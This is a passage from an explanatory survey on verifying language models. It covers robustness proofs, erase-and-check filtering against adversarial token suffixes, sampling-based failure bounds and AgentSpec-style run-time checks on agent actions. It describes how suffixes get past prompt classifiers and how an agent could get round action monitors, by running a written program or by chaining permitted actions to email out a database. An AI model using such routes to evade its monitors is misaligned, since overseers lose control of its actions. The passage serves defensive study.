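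The 662 violations do not show that the classifiers fail on 61 per cent of sentences, because each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers and nobody knows whether any sentence produces it. An adversarial image, by contrast, can be displayed and judged. The 418 proofs hold for every variant used to draw those boxes, but another paraphrase may fall outside them.

The proofs also don't cover Sentence-BERT. They show that any embedding in the box gets the correct class, but not which sentences have embeddings there. At run time, a system can check one sentence at a time by computing its embedding and testing whether it lies in the box, as with the mined regions in earlier sections. An attacker can still search for a harmless-looking change to a sentence that moves its embedding out of the box.

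### Proofs about single layers of GPT-2

Ladner and Althoff apply bound propagation inside language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate one part of a model in order to interpret it. The model's own neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while the replacement's neurons are easier to label. A safety auditor might see, for example, that a prompt activates a neuron labelled "pathogen". This is useful only if the replacement behaves like the original.

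For a given layer, Ladner and Althoff use the verifier to calculate the difference between the original output and the replacement's output. A binary search then finds the smallest δ for which the verifier can prove that every component of this difference stays between −δ and δ for all values in a region. An attack that searches for large differences gives a lower bound on the true δ.

In an early layer of GPT-2, the proved limit for one type of replacement was typically below 1. Paraphrasing a prompt can change the model's own values by about as much, so this limit is not especially small. In later layers, both the proved limit and the differences found by attack were larger, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase. Training the replacement to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the proved limit by about 90 per cent in a middle layer.

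The regions are the weak point, because a paraphrase that was not tried may produce values outside them. Ladner and Althoff run a set of altered prompts through the model and build a region around the values recorded at each layer. A full proof would start with all the synonyms of a prompt and propagate bounds from the first layer to the one under study, but by then the bounds are usually too loose to be informative.

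One proposal for closing this gap is to link the layers. Engineers would choose a box of values for each block of the model and prove that everything in one box leads to values inside the next. If every proof succeeds, together they cover the whole model. At present the boxes are too small, by a factor of five in one layer of GPT-2. Enlarging a box also loosens the bounds on the block's output, so later boxes may have to grow too.

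GPT-2 is not robust to synonyms in general, so even a perfect verifier could not prove that it is. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless, since several continuations of a sentence can be equally good. A specification for a language model would have to state which changes matter, and nobody has a complete definition of that for open-ended text.

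These results are also discouraging for region mining, which depends on similar inputs producing similar activation patterns. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active neurons in a GPT-2 replacement network before and after changes to a sentence. The average overlap corresponded to about 11 shared neurons after a one-word change and about 5 after a language model rephrased the sentence. With another type of replacement network, the figures were about 18 and 14. The comparison is indirect because these neurons belong to the replacement networks, not to GPT-2. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth activation function with no clear "off" state, so the on/off patterns from earlier sections would need a new definition.

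Two brief arXiv searches on 4 December 2026 found no robustness proof for a complete language model of the size companies deploy, and no use of region mining on one. They may have missed relevant work. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues cites one recent attempt, *ZonoGPT*, whose title describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Memory will also be an obstacle, as it already was for Vorobyov and Ilyushin on much simpler networks.

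### Filtering prompts with a certificate

A system can also try to stop harmful prompts before they reach the language model. Many companies do this with a classifier that labels each prompt "harmful" or "safe". Attackers can sometimes get past the classifier by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces a defence called erase-and-check.

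If the attacker can add up to d tokens at the end, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the filter on the whole prompt.
2. It removes the last token and runs the filter again, then removes the last two, and so on up to d.
3. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions "harmful".

One of the versions is the original request without the attacker's tokens. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the system always rejects the prompt, whatever the attacker added. This guarantee requires no bound on the filter's behaviour and holds for a filter of any size, provided the filter always gives the same answer to the same text. It is not statistical, unlike the guarantee from randomized smoothing.

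It also makes the defence easy to evaluate. If the filter detects 95 of 100 harmful requests without an attack, the system will reject at least those 95 after any attack of the permitted kind.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, the numbers are:

| Where the attacker can add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
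| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

If the attacker can scatter only three tokens, there are still 166,751 versions. Kumar and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation.

More checks also cause more false alarms, because one mistaken "harmful" label is enough to reject a safe prompt. If each check had an independent 1 per cent chance of this mistake, 21 checks would reject 19 per cent of safe prompts. The versions of one prompt are similar, so the mistakes are not independent and the real rate may be lower. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as d increased, especially when the filter was Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

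The certificate covers only attacks that add at most d tokens to the original request, not those that rephrase or translate it. It also depends on the filter recognising the original request as harmful, which nobody has proved for harmful requests in general. It does not cover the language model behind the filter, which may respond harmfully to a prompt that looks safe.

### Sampling a distribution of prompts

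Chaudhary and colleagues take a statistical approach to the language model itself. They specify a distribution of prompts and bound the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt drawn from it.

The calculation is the same as for a single box in ε-ProVe. If 459 random prompts all get good answers, engineers can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent. Standard formulas give a somewhat higher limit if a few answers are bad.

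This calculation does not depend on the model's size, and engineers do not need the model's weights. The method's main advantage over bound propagation is therefore that engineers can apply it to the largest commercial models, using a few hundred answers for each distribution.

The limit holds for prompts drawn from a chosen distribution, such as one question with names from different ethnic groups, or a harmful request with random text in front of it. Users may write quite different prompts, and an attacker deliberately searches for the rare ones that the samples missed.

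Even a failure rate of 1 per cent could mean 10,000 bad answers a day for a service that answers a million prompts daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, engineers would need about 4.6 million good answers in a row.

The answers also have to be classified as good or bad. When there are thousands of them, this is often done by another language model, whose mistakes affect the guarantee. If it misses one bad answer in five, a measured limit of 1 per cent on the rate of bad answers corresponds to a true limit of 1.25 per cent.

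### Checking what an agent does

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it take actions, such as running commands or sending emails. Many of these actions have a clear structure, so engineers can write formal rules for them even when they cannot define a good answer to a question. AgentSpec, a 2025 system, checks an agent's actions against such rules while the agent runs.

Suppose an agent may delete files only in its project folder. Monitoring software intercepts each proposed deletion and checks whether the file is in that folder. If it isn't, the software blocks the deletion or asks the user. The size of the language model doesn't affect this check, which takes far less time than generating the command.

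This is run-time verification of one output. It resembles the controller from the previous section, which switches to conventional software when an output violates a safety specification. The result can be as certain as a proof for the action being checked, because the rule either permits that action or does not.

However, a permitted action proves nothing about the network that proposed it. The model might have proposed a forbidden deletion if the user had phrased the request slightly differently, and the check does not examine neighbouring prompts. After 1,000 permitted actions, engineers know only that those 1,000 followed the rules, and they still rely on the software to block any forbidden action the model proposes next.

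The protection also has gaps unless the software intercepts every route to the file system. For example, if the agent writes a program that deletes files and then asks to run it, a rule that blocks only delete commands will let the program run. No general method can determine in advance what every program will do, so engineers have to restrict the program while it runs, for instance by denying it access to other folders.

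Harm can also result from a combination of permitted actions. The agent's job may include reading a customer database and sending emails, but not emailing the database to a stranger. Enforcing a rule against this requires a record of what the agent has read, and the rule may also block legitimate emails.

A system that blocks an action also needs a fallback. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and a rule stops it from depositing the money in another, the system must be able to reverse the withdrawal.
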